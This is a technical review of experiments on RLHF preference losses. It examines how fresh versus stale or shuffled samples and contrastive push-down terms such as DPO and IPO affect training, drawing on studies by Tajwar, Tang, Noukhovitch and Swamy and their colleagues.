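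Min Length is also an unusual task for a language model, because a policy can solve it completely by learning to stop immediately. It is a good test of how quickly a method can move probability to rare outputs, but a poor test of whether the method can find better answers to a question.

The chat experiments used two models, Pythia-1.4B and Mistral 7B. The smaller, Pythia, was trained on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference methods. The reference policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the one that scored higher under a gold reward model was labeled the winner. Mistral had supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers before it was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several models. Its gold reward came from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

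### Slightly fresher samples

On the bandit, online best-of-N learned faster and reached higher rewards when it sampled smaller batches more often. This held for both reward functions, but large batches did much less harm under $R_2$, whose peak is close to the starting policy.

Results on the length tasks were similar. With PPO on Min Length, smaller batches produced shorter responses, and the runs with $B=64$ and $B=128$ improved the proxy reward faster than those with $B=192$ and $B=256$. The gaps in proxy reward were much larger on Skew Length. On Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference. REINFORCE and RWR showed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs.

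On AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues varied the batch size for RWR and REINFORCE. Smaller batches, which keep the samples less stale, gave a higher gold reward with both methods, so staleness did some harm in each case. This is the closest the study comes to crossing on-policy sampling with negative gradients on a chat model, since RWR has only positive weights, while their REINFORCE subtracts the average reward and so lowers the probability of some responses. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show whether staleness did more harm without a negative gradient.

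Batch size might matter for some reason other than staleness. Tajwar et al. standardise rewards in their online methods using the mean and standard deviation of a batch, so a larger batch also gives a steadier baseline. That should have helped the larger batches, but they did worse. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes GRPO runs on mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model and batches of 1,024 to 8,192 responses. Performance was very similar across batch sizes as long as the batch was large enough and the policy took only one step on each, which suggests that batch size itself has little effect under those conditions.

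Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh sampling matters most when the reward peaks in regions that the reference policy rarely visits. The null result on Mode Length is weak support for this. The starting policy already writes responses of about the right length, and in the appendix every algorithm ends up at roughly the same distance from the target, so one can't infer much from batch size making no difference. The bandit with $R_2$ is better evidence, because the starting policy there gets well under half of the maximum reward and has plenty of room to improve. Staleness still hurt performance less than under $R_1$.

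Even so, the dependence on the peak may partly reflect how the experiments measure staleness. A policy that has further to move probably changes more with each update. The same three updates would then leave its samples further from its current distribution, so a given value of $B$ would mean staler samples under $R_1$ than under $R_2$. Separating these explanations would require comparing the tasks at equal divergence between the sampling policy and the current one. Tajwar and colleagues tracked this divergence on the bandit, where it peaked higher with larger batches, but they compared runs at equal batch sizes.

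How stale a method's training data can be also affects how fast training can run. For example, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) give up strictly on-policy training in *Asynchronous RLHF* to make training faster.

### Training on the same samples more than once

Reusing batches did less harm than the experiments on batch size would suggest. On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Best-of-N improved when the number of passes rose from one to two, then got worse with many more. On Skew Length, two or four passes beat one, but PPO became unstable at eight. The bandit results for RWR were erratic. It learned faster with five passes than with two, and faster with ten than with seven, but these reversals look more like noise than a real advantage for particular values of $T$.

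Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of sample reuse to its clipping rule. Best-of-N has no such rule, so repeated training on old samples keeps pulling the policy back towards the one that generated them. But PPO had the same clipping rule in the batch-size experiments, where samples only three updates old did measurable harm. If the reuse runs kept the default batch of 64, the last of eight passes used samples seven updates old, so the number of updates can't explain both results. Perhaps clipping protects better against reused samples than against old samples the policy has not trained on yet. A step on a response changes that response's own probability most, so a repeated response would reach the clipping limit sooner.

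The zero-mean identity suggests another reason why PPO and best-of-N differ. On stale samples, positive weights no longer cancel on average, and they pull the policy back towards the one that generated the batch. Subtracting a baseline removes most of this pull. PPO has a baseline and best-of-N doesn't, so PPO should handle sample reuse better even without clipping. If so, a push-down term helps more when samples are stale, and on-policy sampling and negative gradients would partly substitute for each other. Comparing PPO with best-of-N can't test this explanation, because the methods differ in both clipping and push-down.

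### Adding a push-down term to best-of-N

The cleanest test of the push-down term in the study is a modified version of best-of-N on the bandit. For each prompt, the reference policy writes ten responses. The modified loss raises the best one, as usual, and also pushes down the other nine:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+\beta\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x),$$

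with $\beta$ usually set to 1. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the push-down term and has nothing to do with a KL penalty. The only other change is the probability floor below which the loss stops pushing.

Both versions start from the same policy and use the same kind of data. Neither loss contains the reference policy or gives extra weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, so the comparison avoids the main problems of comparing DPO with supervised training. The modified version did significantly better under both $R_1$ and $R_2$. Tajwar and colleagues first describe it as closing the gap to IPO, but later cite the same figure to say that it is still behind the contrastive method.

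This result is more surprising than it looks, because the added term changes almost nothing at the first step. The ten responses come from the reference policy, which is also where training starts, so the same cancellation applies as for pairs of fresh samples. With $\beta=1$, and ignoring the floor, the nine push-downs together double the expected step without changing its direction. Tuning the learning rate would compensate for that. Apart from noise, the benefit must therefore come from later steps, after the policy has moved away from the reference policy.

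By then the two losses produce different policies. Ordinary best-of-N imitates its data, and a given response is at most ten times as likely to be the best of ten samples as to be a single sample. With enough data, the fully trained policy therefore makes each response at most ten times as likely as it was at the start. This severely limits the reward under $R_1$. If the reference policy draws its tokens independently, the best of ten responses earns only about 0.15 on average, out of a possible 1. Offline IPO, which has a push-down term, reached 0.82.

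A push-down term removes this ceiling because it keeps moving probability away from the nine worse responses after the policy has learned to imitate the best one. So the experiment isolates the term, which seems to let the policy go beyond the best responses in the dataset. This extrapolation is fairly safe on the bandit, where the reward is smooth, but Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that in a language model it can produce good or bad responses.

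In a smaller version of the bandit, with responses of one token instead of ten, best-of-N beat IPO under $R_2$, which fits this explanation. Ten single-token samples from the reference policy will usually include one with a reward above 0.75, so imitating the best of them is close to optimal. Tajwar et al. also suspect that imitation is good enough here because there are few possible responses.

They ran the modified best-of-N only on the bandit, so this contrast has no counterpart in a language model.

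### DPO and IPO against positive-only losses on fixed data

The other offline experiments compare whole losses. On the ten-token bandit, IPO achieved a higher reward for a given KL divergence than the positive-only methods under $R_1$, and its lead over RWR was smaller under $R_2$. On Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced much shorter responses than Pref-FT and also beat offline RWR. All three methods did about equally well on Mode Length. On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO improved the gold reward more than Pref-FT did.

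These results agree with the best-of-N experiment but are harder to interpret. Besides the push-down term, DPO differs from Pref-FT in its reference policy, its weighting of pairs and its use of the losing responses. Training on the losing responses can't fully explain why DPO did better, at least on the length tasks, because offline RWR also trains on them and still did worse than DPO. The tuning was also uneven, since the appendix lists five learning rates and four values of $\beta$ for DPO, or 20 possible combinations, but only four learning rates for Pref-FT.

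For AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, Tajwar and colleagues also report only the gain in gold reward, not how far each policy moved from the reference policy. A push-down term tends to increase this drift, and on the bandit they accounted for it by plotting reward against KL divergence. Without that comparison on the chat models, DPO may have gained more reward for the same amount of drift, or it may have drifted further.

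### What happened to the preferred responses

To see how DPO achieved its gains, Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-likelihoods of winners and losers in held-out pairs. Pref-FT raised both, even though it trained only on winners, and the gap between them ended near zero. DPO opened a larger gap with both Pythia, where the winner's likelihood fell, and Mistral, where it rose.

DPO increased Pythia's gold reward while making the preferred responses less likely, so the improvement must have come from other responses that gained probability. This is again extrapolation beyond the dataset, and in this case it happened to help.

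Tajwar and colleagues ran a more controlled test than these two chat runs on the bandit problem, training with IPO and varying only the number of prompts. With few prompts, the winning responses became more likely and the losing ones less likely. With more prompts, both became less likely, and the probability shifted to responses outside the dataset. They infer that the outcome depends on the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity and on how different the two responses are.

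Later experiments show that the winner's probability can fall even without a large dataset. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with two possible one-token responses. The winner's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Limited capacity can hardly prevent a model from learning one token, so these results rule it out as a general explanation. They don't contradict the bandit result, since extra prompts could still make the problem worse.

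### Contrastive losses on fresh samples

In the last stage, Tajwar and colleagues trained with DPO and IPO on fresh pairs, ranked by the learned reward model or, on the bandit, by the exact reward. The appendix gives final results for three of the problems, with IPO as the contrastive loss on the bandit and DPO on the length tasks. Figures in brackets are the reported spread.

| Method | Samples | Push-down term | Bandit $R_1$, reward | Min Length, final length | Skew Length, final length |
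|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Online DPO/IPO** | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| **PPO** | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| **Online RWR** | Fresh | No | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| **Offline DPO/IPO** | Fixed | Yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |

The online contrastive methods were best or tied for best on all three problems, though all methods did about equally well on Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling and negative gradients are complementary. In their account, fresh sampling finds new responses, while a contrastive loss quickly shifts probability among those found so far.

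The bandit figures support this only in a limited sense. The combination did at least as well as anything else, but each factor seems to have added less when the other was present. Let $d$ be the reward in the missing fourth cell, positive-only training on fixed data. Fresh sampling added $0.92-0.82=0.10$ with a push-down term and $0.88-d$ without one, so the interaction is

$$0.10-(0.88-d)=d-0.78.$$

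This is negative unless $d$ is above 0.78. The ceiling of about 0.15 for offline best-of-N suggests that $d$ was far lower, although offline RWR may have done somewhat better. Part of the negative interaction is unavoidable, because the reward cannot exceed 1 and both online methods came close to that limit. Still, on this problem the two factors look much more like partial substitutes than complements.

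On Min Length, DPO reached a length of 1.0 both with fresh samples (online) and without them (offline), but the online version took 0.4 hours and the offline version took 1.3. Of the length tasks, online DPO reached a better solution than offline DPO only on Skew Length, although the main text describes it as better on the length tasks generally. The offline runs on Skew Length averaged 11.8 with a spread of 14.0, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

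The table also shows that a push-down term alone doesn't predict how well an online method will do. PPO has one and RWR doesn't, yet both finished at 15.8 on Skew Length, while online DPO reached zero. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that contrastive losses give a stronger and less noisy learning signal. A difference in regularisation may matter just as much. Their PPO runs used an adaptive KL penalty that always started from the same coefficient, whereas for DPO they searched over several strengths. The best response on this task is empty, so holding the policy close to ordinary text puts a method at a disadvantage. Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO won't always outperform PPO.

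The study compares fresh and fixed samples most directly by running DPO online and offline, since the loss is the same. However, the online policy also trains on more responses, because it keeps receiving new ones. On the length tasks, the labels also come from different sources: the true preference labels the offline pairs, while a learned reward model ranks the online ones. That model learned from the same preference data, so the online runs had no additional preference labels, and any errors in its rankings would probably have hurt them. The larger supply of responses is a more serious confound. Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data experiment addresses it by giving the offline learner the same responses as the online one in a different order.

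The paper and its appendices include no experiments with online DPO or IPO on AlpacaFarm or UltraFeedback. The chat experiments test slightly fresher samples and contrastive losses only separately. This affects how to read the paper's main claim, which has two versions. In the preprint and on the project page, Tajwar and colleagues report that methods with on-policy sampling *or* a push-down term outperform offline and maximum-likelihood training. In the conference proceedings abstract, they write *and* instead of *or*. For chat models, the evidence for the *or* version is reasonable for the push-down term but indirect for sampling, because it relies on small differences in staleness. If the *and* version means that methods with both features do best, the only evidence for it comes from the bandit and length tasks.

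## Tang et al. (2024): one loss on fresh, shuffled and fixed samples

Tang and colleagues saved every sample an online run had generated and trained an offline policy on them in shuffled order, to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of having more of them. Tajwar and colleagues' comparison of online and offline DPO could not separate the two. Tang and colleagues then repeated the test with a positive-only loss and got a different result, so their study also provides evidence about the push-down term.

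### One set of labels, two ways of using it

The experiment used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. All the models came from the T5X family. For each task, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels. This gold model stood in for human judges and relabelled every training pair. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, which then ranked pairs of fresh responses. The policies and the proxy model each had 770 million parameters.

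Both policies trained with the same IPO loss. The paper writes $\beta$ for the parameter $\tau$ of the IPO formula given earlier, and the default value of 0.1 sets the target margin at $1/(2\beta)=5$. The main text misprints the target as $\beta/2$, which would mean a larger $\beta$ restrains the policy less. The appendix gives $1/(2\beta)$, which fits the paper's description. A standard run took 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each, so an online policy generated 128,000 pairs.

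In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online learner has an advantage because it receives the true reward for whatever it tries. Here the proxy model had learned only from the relabeled pairs, so the online policy had no extra information about the gold model's preferences and was not guaranteed to do better than the offline one.

Performance was the win rate over 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent, with the gold model as judge. The opponent was a policy trained online against the gold model. Policies trained on a proxy tend to improve at first and then get worse, so the choice of stopping point could decide the comparison. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy, to compare the methods at equal divergence. With this many prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.1 percentage points, not counting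 variation between training runs. All prompts came from the training split, so the results don't show how the methods perform on new prompts.

The tuning favoured offline training. The online runs used one configuration, while the offline runs varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of steps. The plots pool all of these runs, so the offline curve reflects the best of many. This matters less for summarisation, because earlier work had already tuned the default configuration extensively on that task.

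Online training still generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The difference in peaks was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two.

### Replaying an online run out of order

The central test has four steps:

1. Run online IPO as usual. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to each of 32 prompts and the proxy model picks the winners.
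2. Save every prompt, response and label in the order in which they appeared.
3. As a check, replay the saved data in that order to a new copy of the starting policy, with the same hyperparameters. The same starting point and the same data should give the same updates.
4. Shuffle the saved pairs at random and train another copy of the starting policy on them.

In the step 3 check, training statistics matched those of the online run to within about 0.1% for most of training, and the final policies performed similarly. Tang and colleagues attribute the small, slowly growing discrepancy to numerical randomness in the hardware. But the learning curves diverged drastically when the replay missed one or two batches or split the same text into different tokens.

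On three of the four tasks, IPO on shuffled data did much worse than online IPO and little better than IPO on the fixed dataset, even after a sweep over learning rates and $\beta$. On the fourth, Chat Arena, it came close to online IPO. The online and shuffled runs used the same prompts, responses and proxy labels, so neither a lack of good responses nor mistakes by the proxy model can explain the gap on the other three tasks.

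The comparison between shuffled and fixed data is harder to interpret because the responses differ and so do the labels, which are gold for the fixed pairs and proxy for the shuffled ones. The proxy model matched the gold model's labels on only about 70–90% of its training pairs, and its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from those pairs. Noisier labels could have offset a benefit from better coverage, so the small improvement over fixed data doesn't show that better coverage has no benefit.

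In a 4,000-step run, complete shuffling moves a pair an average of about 1,300 updates from the step at which it was generated. The stalest samples in Tajwar and colleagues' batch-size experiments were three updates old. Half of the shuffled pairs come from later versions of the policy than the one being trained, so they aren't stale in the usual sense.

Tang and colleagues also tried partial shuffling. The results barely changed until the data were well mixed, and then they got worse. Staleness seems less harmful here than in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, where three updates of staleness did harm, but the two studies measure harm differently. If stale samples only slow a policy's learning, the policy will look worse after a given number of steps but not at a given KL divergence. Noukhovitch and colleagues found this pattern with PPO. When they raised the number of updates between rounds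 of sampling from 1 to 64, the win rate rose more slowly during training, but all the runs stayed on about the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Complete shuffling with IPO was worse because it lowered the curve itself.

### What else changes when the order changes

Tang and colleagues call their shuffled dataset "tandem" after a method from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which studied agents that play Atari games. The name refers to a tandem bicycle, on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. An active agent plays the game and learns from its experience. A passive agent with the same architecture trains on the same batches in the same order, but starts from different random weights. The passive agent generally failed to learn, even though the active agent learned from the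 same data.

Ostrovski and colleagues changed the starting weights but kept the data in its original order. Tang and colleagues did nearly the opposite, shuffling the data and keeping the same starting weights. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) calls an agent "tandem" if it sees the data in the original order and "passive" if it draws at random from the finished collection. By that usage, the shuffled IPO run is closer to a passive agent.

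The difference affects what the shuffling test can show. Shuffling breaks the match between the samples and the current policy, but it also removes the order in which an online run's responses gradually improve, and perhaps any policy would learn more from them in that order. Training a policy with different starting weights on the ordered data could separate these explanations. Step 3 doesn't do this, because its policy starts out identical to the online one and the samples are in effect its own.

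On Atari, the passive agent needed some experience of its own in addition to the ordered data. A share of 10–20% helped substantially, and an even mixture closed the gap completely. This suggests that the match between samples and policy matters more than the curriculum. However, those agents learned to estimate the value of each action, and Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive agents' failure to wrong estimates for actions that were rare in the data. IPO doesn't estimate values, so the result may not apply to it.

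Shuffling also changes the policy that IPO is aiming for. If the responses come from a fixed distribution $\mu$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\mu)/\tau\big),$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, the paper that introduced online IPO, proves that the online version settles where the same formula holds with $\pi$ in place of $\mu$. In other words, the online policy learns to beat its current self, while the shuffled one learns to beat roughly the average policy of the whole run. (This is only approximate, because both responses in a shuffled pair come from the same version of the policy.)

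A stronger opponent makes it easier to tell good responses apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with rewards 3 and 4 win 95% and 98% of the time against an opponent with reward 0. With $\tau=0.1$, the formula then favours the better one by a factor of only 1.3. Against an opponent with reward 3, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and the factor is about 10. Part of the online advantage could therefore come from a better target, even if the order of the data had no effect on learning itself.

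### Data from stronger and weaker policies

Shuffling moves some of the earliest and worst responses to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. To test whether poor responses were the problem, Tang and colleagues built a dataset with only good ones. The final online policy generated both responses to every prompt, and the gold model labeled them. They then ran offline IPO on these pairs for 20,000 steps, with several learning rates. The resulting policies were only slightly better than the starting policy and far worse than the policy that had generated the data.

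In theory, IPO should have improved on the policy that wrote the responses. But the theory assumes that this policy gives every possible response some probability. Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails, since a trained policy effectively covers only a small part of the possible responses.

The gradient suggests a more concrete explanation. IPO raises the winner and lowers the loser by the same amount, so whatever the two responses have in common largely cancels. Here both responses were good, and they probably shared much of what made them better than the starting policy's responses. The policy could therefore learn what separates a very good response from a slightly less good one without learning to write either. Supervised training on the same responses would have pulled the policy directly towards their writer. A Best-of-2 run on these pairs would test this explanation,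 but the paper doesn't report one.

Two more datasets varied how close the responses were to the starting policy:

| Who wrote the two responses | Result with offline IPO |
|---|---|
| **Original dataset** (close to the starting policy) | Among the best |
| **Starting policy and online policy at step 800** | Among the best |
| **Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000** | Clearly worse |
| **Online policy at step 4,000, both responses** | Clearly worse |

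Training worked best when at least one response in each pair was typical of the starting policy. A bigger difference in quality between the two responses didn't help by itself, since pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 did no better than pairs from step 4,000 alone.

The original dataset belongs in the first row because, before any preference training, Tang and colleagues gave the starting policy three to four passes of supervised training on *both* responses of every pair. The fixed responses were therefore close to what the policy would have generated, and Tang and colleagues treat them as if the starting policy had produced both.

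The offline policy started with nearly on-policy data and fell behind because the data were not refreshed as the policy changed. The comparison is a good test of refreshing because the fresh and fixed responses were similar at the start. This similarity also makes the offline baseline stronger than many used in practice. A developer who trains on responses from other models has a mismatch from the first step and would probably see a larger gap.

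### The same test with a positive-only loss

Up to this point, every run used a loss with a push-down term. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three tasks with Best-of-2, which trains only on the winner of each pair. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign, so minimising it would make winners less likely. The text makes clear that they meant ordinary supervised training on winners.)

Fresh samples still beat the fixed dataset on two of the three tasks. On the third, Chat Arena, the two differed little, and fixed data did slightly better at larger KL divergences. The shuffled runs changed more, and with Best-of-2 they gave about the same curve as online training.

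One can split the advantage of fresh over fixed samples into two parts, one for the order of the data and one for their content:

| Loss | Fresh compared with shuffled (order only) | Shuffled compared with fixed (responses and labels) |
|---|---|---|
| **IPO, with a push-down term** | Much better, except on Chat Arena | Little better |
| **Best-of-2, positive-only** | About the same | Better on two of three tasks |

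Nearly all of the advantage of fresh samples over fixed ones depends on training in the order the samples were generated when the loss is IPO, but comes from having different responses to train on when it is Best-of-2. Loss and sampling therefore interact positively, since keeping the samples in order helps more when the loss has a push-down term, as IPO does.

Tajwar and colleagues' bandit results pointed to a negative interaction, but they are compatible with the shuffling result. The fixed data on the bandit contained few good responses, and a push-down term partly made up for this by letting the policy move beyond the responses in the data. In the shuffling test, the data already contained the good responses. A push-down term could make missing responses less harmful and still make a policy more sensitive to the order of the responses in the data.

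The order would matter less to a positive-only loss because half of the shuffled pairs come from later and usually better versions of the policy. Best-of-2 imitates the winners of these pairs, which pulls the policy towards those versions. IPO subtracts the loser's gradient from the winner's, which removes much of this pull, as it may have done with the pairs from the final policy. On fresh samples, the subtraction loses nothing because the average pull towards the policy's own responses is already zero.

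The push-down term can also do harm when the samples come from another policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* splits plain REINFORCE on such data into a positive part, which moves the policy towards the good responses in the dataset, and a negative part, which pushes it away from the bad ones without limit. IPO's target margin restrains the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, but it doesn't stop both from becoming less likely. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the preferred responses from the fixed dataset became less likely under every method they tracked, and offline training lowered their probability the most.

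The Best-of-2 comparison covers only the KL divergences that those runs reached, and the curves must be close at first because they all start from the same policy. The range was wide enough to reveal the disadvantage of fixed data on two tasks, but order might still matter at larger divergences. It should matter eventually, because Best-of-2 on a saved dataset can at most reproduce the average winner in it, while an online policy can keep improving on its own winners.

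IPO and Best-of-2, like DPO and Pref-FT, differ in more than the push-down term. Only IPO includes the reference policy and a target margin, and either could contribute to the interaction. A cleaner test would be to add a push-down term to Best-of-2, as Tajwar and colleagues did with best-of-N on their bandit, and then shuffle the data.

### Two later studies of loss and staleness

Noukhovitch and colleagues found what looks like the opposite interaction. They trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model to judge the summaries. In each round, they sampled enough responses from the policy for $N$ updates, then made those updates before sampling again. Every run had 256 updates in total, so a larger $N$ meant staler samples and fewer rounds.

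As $N$ rose from 1 to 16, online DPO kept much more of its performance than PPO, Best-of-2 or RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the reward of another response to the same prompt. Best-of-2 served as a control because it also samples two responses per prompt. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO tolerates stale samples because its loss is contrastive. However, PPO and RLOO also lower the probability of some responses, so that alone can't explain online DPO's tolerance.

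Part of the conflict with the shuffling test may come from comparing policies after the same number of updates. Imitating the winners of pairs can at most double a response's probability before the next round, so Best-of-2 must slow down as $N$ grows. Tajwar and colleagues' best-of-N has the same kind of limit, but online DPO does not. Best-of-2 also used a third of the other methods' learning rate because it overfitted quickly.

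The samples also differ. All the stale samples in these runs came from earlier versions of the policy, so imitating them held the policy back, whereas the shuffled datasets also contained responses from later versions. Positive-only losses may still work on samples in the wrong order when some are better than the policy's own responses, and do worse when none are. Neither study tests this directly, which would require comparing both losses on both kinds of data at equal KL divergence.

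*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) also supports the original interaction. Yunhao Tang, who worked on the shuffling experiments, is a co-author. The study keeps the REINFORCE loss and varies only the baseline. When samples are strictly fresh, this changes nothing on average, by the zero-mean identity. But Arnal and colleagues prove that when samples come from a fixed policy, the baseline determines where training ends up, at least for a model with a separate logit for each response. If the baseline is below the sampling policy's average reward, the trained policy does at least as well as the sampling policy and keeps a range of responses. If the baseline equals or exceeds that average, the trained policy usually collapses onto a single response, which need not be the best one.

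They saw the same threshold when they trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and they updated the sampling policy only every 250 steps. With the average reward of each group of eight answers as the baseline, all seven runs collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, which puts slightly less weight on failures, made training much more stable.

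This agrees with the IPO and Best-of-2 results, where pushing responses down was also riskier on samples from another policy. The comparison is also cleaner here because the rest of the loss stays the same. But the main experiments kept the 250-step interval throughout, so the claim that the baseline would be harmless on fresh samples rests on the theory. The tasks also have right and wrong answers, and a collapse in accuracy is a more extreme failure than the lower win rates of shuffled IPO.

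### Classification accuracy and model size

Online training may have done better because the proxy model was better than the offline policy at telling good responses from bad. A policy trained with IPO can also be used as a classifier, by picking whichever of two responses has risen more in probability relative to the reference policy. On the fixed pairs, the offline policies' choices matched the gold model's about 60–70% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the proxy model.

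But online policies scored just under 50% on the same pairs, about chance, and still wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline checkpoints, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Making an offline policy a better classifier is therefore unlikely to close the gap with online policies by itself. The proxy model's accuracy may still help the online policy, an idea that Swamy and colleagues later developed.

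None of the policies, online or offline, ranked pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal IPO policy would rank them perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from the ideal. That is a reason to be wary of explanations based on the policy a loss would eventually produce, including the difference in targets described above.

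Finally, Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters while keeping the proxy model the same. For each size, they compared each method's best results with the best online results. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online IPO narrowed considerably as the policy grew. The gap between fixed and online data narrowed much more slowly.

Tang et al. conclude that coverage explains more of the online advantage in larger models. However, they gave the larger policies smaller batches and fewer training steps to save computation. A policy changes less in a shorter run, so the shuffled samples are closer to what it would generate at each step, and this alone could narrow the gap between shuffled and online data. In the supervised stage, the 770-million-parameter policy was trained for three to four passes over the preference data, the 3-billion one for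 about one and the 11-billion one for about half. The fixed responses may therefore have been less typical of the largest policy, which could have kept the gap between fixed and online data from closing.

Other experiments make it plausible that model size matters. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO was more robust to stale samples as the policy grew from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but enlarging the reward model didn't have this effect. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments on simple control tasks, wider networks reduced the passive agent's disadvantage, but deeper ones increased it. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so those results don't predict which effect would be larger.

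## Swamy et al. (2025): the same DPO loss with and without fresh samples

Tang and colleagues' online policy did better than the offline one, even though its labels came from a model trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. To explain this, Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline training with DPO as the only loss. They tested several explanations and concluded that online training works because judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

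### One loss, two sources of pairs

Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. After supervised fine-tuning on 117,000 example summaries, the offline policy is trained with one pass of DPO over about 93,000 pairs of summaries. Many different policies wrote the summaries in these pairs, and people labelled the pairs.

For online training, Swamy and colleagues first fit a reward model to the same pairs. The reward model starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, with an added linear layer that outputs a score. The policy then generates 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst as a pair. The learning rate, batch size, $\beta$ and number of updates match the offline run. GPT-4o judges the trained policies by comparing their summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The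 win rates below are averages over three training seeds.

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised fine-tuning only** | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| **Offline DPO** | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| **Offline DPO, two passes** | 52.2% | – |
| **Online DPO from the supervised model** | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| **Online DPO from the offline DPO model** | 59.3% | 59.4% |

After the same number of updates from the same starting model, the online policy was about six points ahead at both sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, a second pass of offline DPO added 2.5 points, while an online round instead added 9.6. The standard error of a win rate on 600 posts is about 2 points, so the difference between the two online runs at 2.8 billion parameters could easily be noise.

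Online training might exploit a weakness in GPT-4o's scoring. In their preprint, Swamy and colleagues therefore also scored policies without GPT-4o, by combining how well a policy fitted the human labels with how far it had drifted from the reference policy. An online round after offline DPO improved that score too.

"Online" here means only that the policy generates the samples itself, and to save computation it generates them all once, before DPO begins. One pass through them takes about 725 updates, so the last samples are about 725 updates old when DPO uses them. Tang and colleagues used pairs close to the starting policy's own output as their *offline* baseline.

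The two arms also differ in more than who wrote the responses. A reward model labels the online pairs, while people labelled the offline ones. The online pairs are the best and worst of 25 summaries, which probably differ more in quality than two arbitrary ones. The loss also differs slightly, because the online runs multiply the logits by ten to match the policy's sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The same change in the underlying logits can then move DPO's margin much further, so $\beta=0.05$ may not restrain the policy equally in both arms.

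The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of sampling and relabelling under a contrastive loss. Every DPO run has a push-down term, so the results can't show whether that term helps, or whether fresh samples matter more when it is present. Supervised training on the best of the same 25 summaries would have provided a positive-only arm. The result of that run can't be derived algebraically, because the cancellation for pairs of fresh samples requires keeping both sampled responses. Here 23 of the 25 are discarded, so the loser's expected gradient is not the exact opposite of the winner's, even at the first update.

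### Why the fresh samples should not have helped

The reward model learned about human preferences only from pairs that offline DPO also used. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, states that processing a dataset cannot add information to it. Generating new summaries and scoring them with that reward model therefore adds no information about human preferences.

Swamy and colleagues turn this into two theorems. For the simpler one, Theorem 2.2, leave out the reference policy. Offline training then looks for the policy that maximises

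$$\sum\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

while reward modelling looks for the reward function that maximises

$$\sum\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the available reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. The two searches are then identical, and the best reward function is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that offline training finds. Reinforcement learning on $\hat r$, with a bonus for varied output, looks for the policy closest in reverse KL divergence to the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. That distribution is $\hat\pi$, so online training finds the same policy as offline training.

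Theorem 2.3 extends this to DPO with a reference policy, as long as the model can represent the best policies. Neither theorem requires the pairs to cover the possible responses well.

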